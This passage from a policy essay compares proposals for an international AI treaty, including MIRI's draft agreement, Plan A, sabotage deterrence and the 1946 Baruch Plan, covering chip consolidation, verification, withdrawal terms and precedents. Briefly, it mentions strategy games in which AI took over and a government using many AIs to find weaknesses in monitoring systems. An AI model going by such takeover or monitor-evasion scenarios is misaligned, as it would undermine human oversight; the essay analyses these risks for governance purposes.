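The estimate in the 2040 row is sensitive to the growth rate. The explosion would take about a day and a half at the low end of the scenario's range for the later 2030s, and about five hours at the high end. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that such speeds are impossible, because some experiments take a week however many chips a developer has. This is a good reason to distrust the shortest estimates, but even if the true speed-up in 2040 were a tenth of the calculated one, the explosion would take less than a week.

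Research methods, as well as chips, could fuel an intelligence explosion. Plan A would make AI research public but ban the use of methods that governments considered too dangerous, so a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also be able to start an explosion, since Plan A is designed to let them catch up. Each might then be tempted to move first, for fear that another would.

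The danger matters most if the deal is likely to fail. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The project has also played about ten strategy games that began with something like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two in which governments restricted computation for several years without learning much about safety. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, development sped up, and AI took over. The players in those two games had left out Plan A's public research records, so the games are not a fair test of the full plan.

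### Would anyone press the button?

Davidson sees three obstacles to destroying the chips in time. The other government has to detect the violation, perhaps within days. It has to reach the data centers before the violator can defend them or send its models elsewhere. And it has to decide to go ahead, which worries him most.

Kokotajlo says research data centers would publish their activity continuously, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot anything alarming. This should work well against a company that breaks the rules openly. But Davidson is considering a government that tampers with the monitoring system before breaking the rules, possibly using millions of expert AIs to search for weaknesses. Publishing the records would then be little help, because they could be false.

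Davidson would keep a country's troops away from the data centers it has abroad, so that it couldn't defend them. But he sees no easy solution once a third power catches up. If some European data centers were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, neither country could destroy them all. China and Europe could then start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States couldn't stop it.

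Carrying out the threatened sabotage is a hard decision because the other side could retaliate. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under mutual assured destruction by deterring Russia from attacking America. Under Plan A, it could allow cheating to continue, because China might not destroy a cheating America's data centers for fear of losing its own. Both countries would have more to lose as their economies came to depend on AI. Davidson argues that the violator's chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or it could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies.

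China would also weaken itself relative to the United States. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps chips in storage that nobody can destroy, in proportion to what it had before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. If the exposed data centers were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

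Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He says governments would not use the threat in ordinary quarrels because carrying it out would be so damaging, but they would still act if they expected a rival to conquer or destroy them. If the danger seemed smaller, they might let the violator continue and hope for the best. He considers even that outcome better than today's race, since several years of slower and more open research would have come first. But governments would be least likely to act if they had wrongly judged the project to be safe, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will make this kind of mistake.

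Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone could check it. Governments would also have to trust AI with a decision that is supposed to protect them from untrustworthy AI.

His main alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories while allowing algorithms to improve slowly. If that deal failed, companies would need years to build more chips. Governments could also change course more easily, because adding chips later would be easier than destroying valuable ones. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant, though he prefers his own plan. One argument for his plan is that governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Another is that extra chips would let developers use safer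 methods that need more computation. The 2025 drafts restrict both chip production and research on algorithms, so they would leave less capacity for rapid AI progress after a collapse than either plan, but people would get fewer of AI's benefits.

### Pre-emption and false alarms

Friedman has the opposite worry from Davidson, that governments would destroy the data centers too readily. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's submarines and hidden missiles can survive an attack, so neither side has to fire first. The data centers would be valuable and exposed, so in a crisis, he argues, a government might seize or destroy the other side's sites before it lost its own, or attack in response to a false alarm.

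This comparison leaves out that a surprise nuclear attack might destroy the missiles that would be used in reply, while striking data centers first would give no such protection. If China destroyed American data centers in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy Chinese ones in Canada, and would probably do so the same day.

Friedman's argument is stronger when the two sides have different amounts to lose. Mutual destruction would restore a ten-to-one American lead because of the chips in storage. An American president who saw China catching up might find that attractive, even if China had broken no rule. Plan A could reduce the temptation by storing more equal numbers of chips, but the United States would then have to give up some of its lead when it signed. A country might also attack to capture chips. If its troops could take a data center before the staff destroyed the chips,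 the attacker would gain what the owner lost.

False alarms are harder to dismiss, because Davidson's calculations imply that governments might have only days to decide. A government may have to risk acting on a false alarm, because it may be too late if it waits for better evidence. Fewer chips would slow the race and give governments more time to check.

### Gathered chips as targets

Sabotage works best when an industry's chips are concentrated in a few huge data centers. A saboteur then has a reasonable chance of damaging most of the chips that matter, but would have to disable nearly every site if they were scattered. MAIM was plausible in 2025 partly because companies had already concentrated their chips for commercial reasons.

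Threatening sabotage could undermine this arrangement by leading the other government to make sabotage harder. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might respond to a Chinese threat by fortifying its data centers, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. A government that felt threatened would have good reason to do all three. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a provocation, but it would also protect against criminals and terrorists, so a government could always claim that as its motive.

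Supporters of MAIM therefore want some kind of agreement too. One of them suggested, in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, that governments might agree to centralize their chips, reveal where they are and leave them vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". Delaney thinks a lasting balance depends on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to cheat first. Abecassis, starting from the critics' side, proposes moving the red line to an earlier stage, either the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A government would then threaten to sabotage an unauthorized cluster of chips, which is close to what the 2025 drafts would allow.

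Threatened sabotage depends on consolidation much more than a consolidation treaty depends on the threat of sabotage. Inspectors can count chips in declared facilities even if no one is prepared to bomb those facilities, though a great power that expected no response might ignore what the inspectors found. Sabotage could be useful before a treaty, by persuading leaders that a race would not succeed, and afterwards as a last resort, but it is a poor substitute for the treaty itself. A government that relies on sabotage needs its rival's chips to stay in a few large, exposed sites, and the rival is unlikely to leave them there unless the government does the same with its own chips.

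## Bringing states in, and what happens when they leave

A treaty to gather chips has to give governments reasons to join and stay. The United States and China would each give up something the other wants, and they would have to decide which goes first.

### What members get

Under the MIRI agreement, members could own AI chips and use them under supervision. Article I denies non-members the chips and the factories that make them. In an essay about countries that stay out, MIRI adds other benefits of joining, including use of the coalition's data centers for socially useful work and technical help for poorer countries. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring, so small countries could join later at lower cost. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services, limits on materials for their chip industries, close surveillance by foreign intelligence agencies, and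 possibly sanctions.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar trade, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and got nuclear power as compensation. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to help one another with equipment and information. In Article VI, they promise to negotiate toward nuclear disarmament.

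The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member build its own enrichment plant if it accepts inspection. The MIRI agreement would be less generous, requiring members to get American and Chinese approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. But its limits on training would be fairer because they would also bind the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs.

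Neither bargain works well if countries can get the benefits without joining. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested bombs in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it reactors and fuel. An AI coalition might be tempted to make similar exceptions for a large market or a useful ally. A country with no AI industry would be protected from superintelligence whether it joined or not, so the main thing the coalition could withhold from it is access to chips.

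### Can the coalition work without everyone?

Critics of the agreement say a few holdouts could ruin it by building superintelligence while everyone else waits. MIRI replies that holdouts could not get the hardware, because so few countries supply it. If the coalition included those countries and China, outsiders could not make competitive chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also check that nobody abroad was using their data centers remotely for forbidden work.

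The essay acknowledges that holdouts could still cause trouble. A member might secretly move its research to a country without inspectors. A few leading researchers could emigrate and greatly strengthen a small program. Companies outside the coalition would have lower costs, so companies inside it would lobby their governments to leave. Members would therefore forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, ban imports of foreign AI services, and pay former AI developers to do safer work.

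These measures would probably stop a poor country that started with few chips, but they seem less likely to stop a medium-sized country that already has many. A country with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in little more than a day, and France, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, have more than that. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, and that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, though it expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

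MIRI's plan assumes that the United States and China lead. eva b, a LessWrong writer, presents a plan for the case where they don't. Middle powers would form the first coalition and use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to accept a verification system such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's proposal. A group that included the Netherlands and South Korea would have leverage, because the world depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. But the United States could threaten or reward the members one at a time, and most of them rely on it for trade or defense.

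### A wartime alliance

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay argues that leaders would work with rivals and accept large costs if they came to see superintelligence as a danger on that scale. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output.

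The comparison explains why rivals might sign an agreement, but it explains less well why they would comply. Germany was an outside enemy, whereas the most likely builders of superintelligence would be members of the coalition. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb without telling their Soviet ally, whose spies stole the bomb's secrets. An AI agreement would have to prevent similar secret projects.

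The essay acknowledges possible objections that the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The wartime alliance against Germany lasted about four years, and MIRI's halt might need to last for decades. If the halt worked, voters and leaders who had never seen a dangerous AI might doubt that the danger had been real.

A reader of the LessWrong version of MIRI's *The Coalition* suggested that states might form such an alliance even if they thought superintelligence was easy to control, because they would fear an opponent having it. The reader hoped the United States and China would keep the technology from everyone else, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. This looks easier to negotiate, but the two countries could keep racing each other, which is the danger the MIRI agreement is meant to remove.

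### Who gives up what first

Disagreement over the order of steps helped defeat the 1946 plan. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its technical knowledge only after an adequate control system was working and the punishments for violations were agreed. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. In 1948 it offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, but most governments still refused. The United States could dismantle a few dozen bombs quickly, but an inspectorate would take years to build, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

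The sequence Baruch proposed would have left the Soviet Union exposed instead, and Soviet leaders had reason to be suspicious. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. The US stockpile grew from about nine bombs that summer to about 50 two years later.

An AI halt avoids part of this problem because both countries would stop large training runs on the same day, but they would stop from unequal positions. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence and that a shortage of computing power holds the laboratories back. On that view, a halt would keep the United States from using its extra chips to build better models and keep China from catching up. If the deal failed, the United States would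 restart with far more chips than China. Each government could therefore believe that it was making the larger sacrifice.

A simple calculation shows when a government would take the risk. Suppose it scores a halt by both sides at 10, a race between them at 4, racing alone at 6, and halting while its rival races at 2. If *h* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, the government should halt when

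10*h* + 2(1 − *h*) > 6*h* + 4(1 − *h*),

which is true when *h* is above one third. Good inspections could raise *h* past that point. But if the government thinks that racing alone would bring it lasting dominance, and scores that at 12, no value of *h* is high enough. Inspections can reassure leaders who fear superintelligence, but they can't persuade leaders who want to own it.

### The six stages

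In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their agreement. They call this route a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They don't list what each country would risk at each stage, but the steps suggest the main risks.

| Stage | Main steps | American risk | Chinese risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Joint declaration on AI; promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals; early tracking of chips | Keeping a promise that China secretly breaks | The same, and revealing how many smuggled chips it has |
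| 2. Transparency | Secure communication channels; yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centers; notice of large training runs | Showing China what to steal or sabotage | Giving the US a list of targets and reasons for tighter export controls |
| 3. Limits and tests | Talks on a training ban and chip consolidation; trials of monitoring methods | Exposing its most advanced chips and security to inspectors | Exposing the weaknesses of its chip industry |
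| 4. Agreement in force | Training ban, consolidation and research limits | Losing its lead and much of its AI companies' expected growth | Being held in second place |
| 5. Preparation | Work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects | Waiting while a secret program advances | The same |
| 6. Superintelligence | Careful development using the solutions found | A sudden Chinese race | An American head start from a larger stock of chips |

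The early stages require little, and a government that regretted them could stop without much loss. Most of the burden comes at stage 4, when companies would have to end their largest projects and move their smaller clusters. The appendix gives no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so a government could stay at stage 2 for years and be seen as a cooperative partner without accepting any limit.

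Delay would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would be nearly 20,000 times as efficient after nine years. A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP when talks began, more than any run so far has used.

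Negotiations might also start a rush to finish huge training runs before the deadline, because companies could keep using older models. Governments could prevent this by freezing the size of training runs when serious talks began. They could also reduce the jump at stage 4 by each opening one large data center to the other's inspectors, then five, then all of them. If one stopped, the other could stop too, having given away only about as much as it had received.

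### Taiwan

Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which can't easily sign a treaty alongside China because China claims it as territory and most governments don't recognize it as a country. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not treated as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear plants under an agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and admit inspectors to its chip factories.

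The nuclear precedent shows that inspectors can work in a place whose status is disputed, but it offers less assurance that inspections are enough. Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons program despite being inspected. The United States forced it to end the program in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America. American influence mattered at least as much as the inspections, because Taiwan depended on the United States for protection.

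A chip agreement would also require more of Taiwan. China would receive everything the inspectors reported, including details of the industry that gives other countries a strong reason to care about the island's safety. A cap on chip production would make that industry less important. Under a literal reading of Article I, only members may own factories that make AI chips, so Taiwan would need a written exception to keep its own. Without one, China could call Taiwanese factories illegal and cite the article on protective actions against them. Taiwan would have good reason to insist on American guarantees before letting the inspectors in.

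### Leaving the agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would complete the withdrawal, and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty does not require a country that leaves to give up what it built as a member.

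The MIRI agreement has the same test of extraordinary events but much harder terms:

- The country must give 12 months' notice.
- During that time, it must either move its covered clusters and its chipmaking equipment out of the country, to a place the governing council approves, or permanently disable them.
- It must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.
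- Other countries may still take protective action against it afterwards if they find credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

In effect, the ban would still bind a country that left the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They fear that if one country left so it could race ahead on AI, others would follow.

The terms would work best on a country that wanted to leave for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as a quarrel over costs. A government that planned to race would have no reason to give a year's warning, because it could seize its data centers first and announce its departure later. The draft doesn't specify whether the United States or China, if it left, would keep its council veto during the notice period. With a veto, the departing country could reject every proposed destination for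 its chips.

Strict exit terms can also deter states from joining. A government would know that a later government could leave only by giving up the country's whole AI industry, which the US Senate might find difficult to accept. Easier terms, such as letting a departing country keep its chips as long as they stay switched off under foreign seals, might bring in more members but would give the remaining members less protection.

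### When would the halt end?

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt but leave the details open. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving such problems over several years, and would have to generally agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting the halt would also require strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

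Supporters of Plan A object that this is not an exit plan. They think safety researchers will learn most by studying the most capable models that people can still control, and that a ban on bigger models and better algorithms would slow this work. They also expect a long halt to collapse, possibly before anyone has solved the problem. Defenders of the halt answer that the governing body could loosen the limits once developers had persuasive evidence of safety, and that specifying now exactly what evidence to require would be guesswork. After that, they say, the two plans would look much alike.

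The defenders are right that nobody can write the final safety test today. But researchers still need a way to produce the evidence, and it would be hard to show that a method works on very capable AI without building such an AI. Article IV partly solves this by letting the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, though the United States or China could veto an exemption, as either could veto ending the halt. Scher and colleagues also admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project is getting ahead against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

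### Where governments stand in December 2026

On 25 September 2026, during a visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name is less close to MIRI's concerns than it sounds. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. The incident channel resembles a step in stage 2 of MIRI's scenario, but neither statement commits anyone to limit training or gather chips.

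Two weeks earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September, days after an employee resigned over safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him. Amodei wanted independent auditors and global cooperation on rules (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Those measures could slow the companies without moving any chips. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*.

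Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Casar's priority for the next Congress is now a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. The bill's main provisions cover what developers may build but don't specify where they must keep their chips.

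Britain wants other countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover principles for human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles don't require countries to consolidate chips. So far, only proposals by researchers and campaigners include that requirement, such as the 2025 drafts, Plan A and the plan for a coalition of middle powers.

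Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found the same year that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Neither question covered Chinese inspectors in American data centers or the consequences of leaving a treaty, so the answers are weak evidence about support for the MIRI agreement.

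## Which precedents the drafters cite

Scher and colleagues name fifteen earlier arms control treaties as precedents for the MIRI agreement, from a 1922 limit on battleships to the 2010 American-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons. They never mention the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy, though some campaigners for an AI treaty cite it by name. The citations show which history the drafters want officials to think of, but they are weaker evidence of where the drafters got their ideas.

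### Fifteen treaties

The draft treaty has 15 notes on precedent, one after the preamble and one after each article except the definitions. Eleven cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA. Eight, counting footnotes, cite treaties between Washington and Moscow, and seven cite the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website cites nine of the same fifteen treaties in its articles and footnotes. Each article also has a separate discussion of precedents, so the total may be higher.

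The MIRI notes repeatedly cite three American-Soviet treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against missiles, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range nuclear weapons.

| Part of the MIRI agreement | Main precedents |
|---|---|
| Preamble and purpose (Article I) | Non-Proliferation Treaty; ban on blinding laser weapons |
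| Governing bodies (III) | INF and START treaties; IAEA board; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Training limits (IV) | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; Washington Naval Treaty; START I |
| Chip registers and consolidation (V) | Washington Naval Treaty; START I; Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA inspections |
| Chip production (VI) | INF Treaty; Non-Proliferation Treaty; export control groups |
| Checks on chip use (VII) | INF Treaty; START I; IAEA cameras; American reactor and meat inspectors |
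| Research limits (VIII and IX) | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; American secrecy and export laws; jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists |
| Intelligence and challenge inspections (X) | ABM Treaty; IAEA safeguards; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Disputes (XI) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Protective actions (XII) | UN Charter; sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes against Iran; bombing of Iraq |
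| Tests of AI models (XIII) | START I; IAEA Statute |
| Amendment and withdrawal (XIV and XV) | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; Biological Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty |

Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Whether it shows even that the plan can be carried out depends on how closely the old rule matches the new one, and the match varies a good deal.

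### How well the precedents fit

Numerical limits have good precedents. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The cap made it harder to develop larger warheads, much as a cap on training is meant to make it harder to develop more capable models. Some treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START I required each side to retire more than four thousand warheads.

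The later history of two of these treaties is less encouraging. American officials spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of testing above 150 kilotons, while seismologists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from its tremor. The two countries ratified the test treaty only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure. Inspectors who had to estimate hidden training from power readings could face similar disputes. The naval limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice of leaving.

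The drafters can cite precedents for chip registers, such as the lists of warships that governments exchanged in 1922 and the site diagrams and coordinates they exchanged under START I. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 plants that made chemical weapons, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed.

Gathering the chips is the most distinctive part of the agreement, but the precedent for it is much weaker. Scher and colleagues give one example, a START I rule against keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. That rule kept two kinds of equipment apart so that inspectors wouldn't confuse them. It supports the drafters' request that states keep AI chips away from other computers, but it didn't require anyone to bring missiles together. Scher and colleagues leave out a better example from START I, which confined the launchers of truck-mounted missiles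 to bases of at most five square kilometers each so that the other side could count them.

The INF Treaty offers a model for monitoring factories. For thirteen years, inspectors could stand at the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh the larger vehicles that came out and sometimes x-ray them, but they couldn't enter the plants or the vehicles. This works for missiles because moving one takes a large truck. Chips are harder to monitor this way because they fit in a pocket and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, their abilities are hard to judge from the outside. Data centers are harder still, since a trained model can be sent out over a network cable.

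START I is a more helpful precedent for sharing secrets. Each side gave the other nearly all the data that its missiles radioed back during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play the recordings. A nuclear missile's performance is among the most sensitive information a country has, so this is evidence that rivals will exchange technical data when they want a treaty badly enough. The drafters see it as a precedent for reporting what chips have been doing and for testing new AI models.

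The notes to Article VIII cite no treaty as a precedent for the ban on research. Their examples are mostly American laws and wartime operations, such as the mission to capture German nuclear scientists before the Soviet Union could. One example is a warning, since the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996 and then largely gave up as the technology spread. Another example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, and most of them wanted the field to continue.

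Protective actions have many precedents in practice but few in law. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. None of the targets had signed a treaty that allowed other members to bomb it, whereas Article XII would require China and the United States to accept such a term.

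One of the export control precedents in the notes is CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from communist ones, including China. The reference is diplomatically awkward, since Chinese negotiators might wonder why an agreement between equals cites it.

### The missing plan of 1946

Neither the MIRI agreement, including its four appendices, nor the articles and footnotes of the book treaty mention Baruch, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report or the proposed Atomic Development Authority. In both preambles, the members recall "prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements", which excludes the 1946 plan because it never became an agreement.

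Both drafts do cite something else from 1946, the US Atomic Energy Act. President Truman signed it on 1 August, less than seven weeks after Baruch's speech. Scher and colleagues cite its secrecy rule and its penalties. The drafters don't use the part of the Act that made the American government the owner of all the bomb material in the country and of the plants that produced it, under a commission whose first chairman was David Lilienthal. Congress adopted this ownership model at home while diplomats were still arguing about it at the UN.

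The MIRI agreement's drafters could easily have known about the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 history of the plan, written to draw lessons for powerful technologies such as AI, was well known among AI policy researchers. But no title in the agreement's bibliography concerns the events of 1946.

Among the other proposals, MAIM and Plan A draw on Cold War deterrence, and the IOCCR draws on the European Coal and Steel Community. The signatories of the 2023 open letter on aitreaty.org had CERN in mind when they proposed a shared laboratory, though it may look like a descendant of the 1946 Authority.

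### Who invokes Baruch by name

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is the main group that claims the 1946 Baruch Plan as its precedent. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, convened it in July 2024. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* describes the original plan as international control of all dangerous research, arsenals, facilities and supplies. That summary is fair, but it leaves open whether control requires ownership, the question on which Baruch and the consultants disagreed.

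Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, shares the ambition of the 1946 plan but rejects the way governments negotiated it. He wants a powerful global organization with a federal structure, designed by an assembly of countries modeled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The United States, China and other strong states would have extra weight in the assembly. He argues that the two superpowers shouldn't write the treaty alone, because other countries would refuse to obey strict rules they had no part in making.

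In a later appeal for funds, Guerreschi describes a campaign to persuade about a dozen people around President Trump that he should lead a treaty with Xi Jinping, and writes that the matter is up to those two men. He stresses that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born. He uses the plan largely as a sales pitch, presenting the treaty as a chance for Trump to succeed where Truman failed. Neither of Guerreschi's posts specifies who would own or run AI chips, so the coalition uses Baruch's name but has no clear position on the most unusual part of his plan.

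The appeal also lists prominent people who, according to Guerreschi, have independently called for or endorsed the Baruch model. He states that they are not coalition members, but it is harder to establish what they endorsed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is on the list because of The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). The columnist who met him reports that he "drew an analogy" between the Baruch Plan and the need for countries to work together to stop harmful AI from spreading. The columnist describes the plan as failed in the same sentence, and drawing an analogy with it falls well short of proposing to repeat it. Anthropic has since argued for keeping advanced chips away from China, which would be hard to combine with putting them under joint control.

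Yoshua Bengio's statement is stronger. The coalition quotes him as calling the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore" in a July 2024 podcast. This endorses only looking into the idea, and his written proposal is different. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he asks whether the world needs a "plan B" in case regulation fails to prevent misuse, extreme concentration of power or a threat to humanity's survival, and he proposes a network of laboratories working in the public interest. The 1946 Authority would have done research too, but its power would have come from owning the uranium and the plants.

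The coalition does not quote the other three people. It reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested the Baruch Plan in a podcast in December 2023, and that Ian Hogarth of Britain's AI Safety Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to it as a model. Because someone can cite the 1946 plan as an example of boldness, of international control or of how such efforts fail, the list is weak evidence that people in AI want an international body to own the chips, though it is good evidence that they think about the plan.

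### Citing a treaty and copying it

Drafters have a good reason to leave out a failed plan even if they learned from it. Scher and colleagues cite precedents to show that governments can accept this kind of rule, so a plan that governments rejected wouldn't help their case. The lack of any mention of the 1946 plan is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't borrow from it. Suppose 30% of drafters who had borrowed from the plan would mention it, and 5% of those who hadn't. If borrowing and not borrowing seemed equally likely at first, finding no mention would lower the chance of borrowing only from 50% to about 42%.

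Drafters can also write a clause first and find a precedent for it afterward. The drafters say that their reasons for expecting the agreement to work are often specific to AI. They probably decided that chips had to be in one place for inspectors to monitor them, and then looked for a treaty with a similar provision. That would explain why the START I example fits so loosely.

Copied wording is better evidence. In the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which meant spy satellites and similar equipment. The AI drafts contain almost the same promise, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the source. They keep the term even though they think some governments may have dropped it. The withdrawal clause, which refers to "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", comes from the same group of treaties.

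In both drafts, a footnote about protecting secret data refers to the information that "the IAEA" should be allowed to see, but the drafters must mean their own inspectors. The repeated mistake shows that the second draft reuses text from the first, and it suggests that the drafters had the IAEA's inspectors in mind. Neither draft uses the characteristic vocabulary of 1946, such as "dominion" over raw materials.

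Similar ideas can also arise independently. The 1946 plan and the AI drafts both make an unapproved site a violation in itself, but anyone who finds it hard to check how people use something will consider banning it outside approved places. Independently of the 1946 plan, American law makes it a crime to possess an unregistered still for making spirits, so investigators don't have to catch the owner selling untaxed liquor.

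The AI drafters may still have picked up ideas from the 1946 plan through the IAEA, even if they never read Baruch. The IAEA's power to hold surplus plutonium and its duty to spread out its stores both resemble parts of that plan. But the drafters mostly borrowed the IAEA's inspections and did not adopt its little-used power to take custody.
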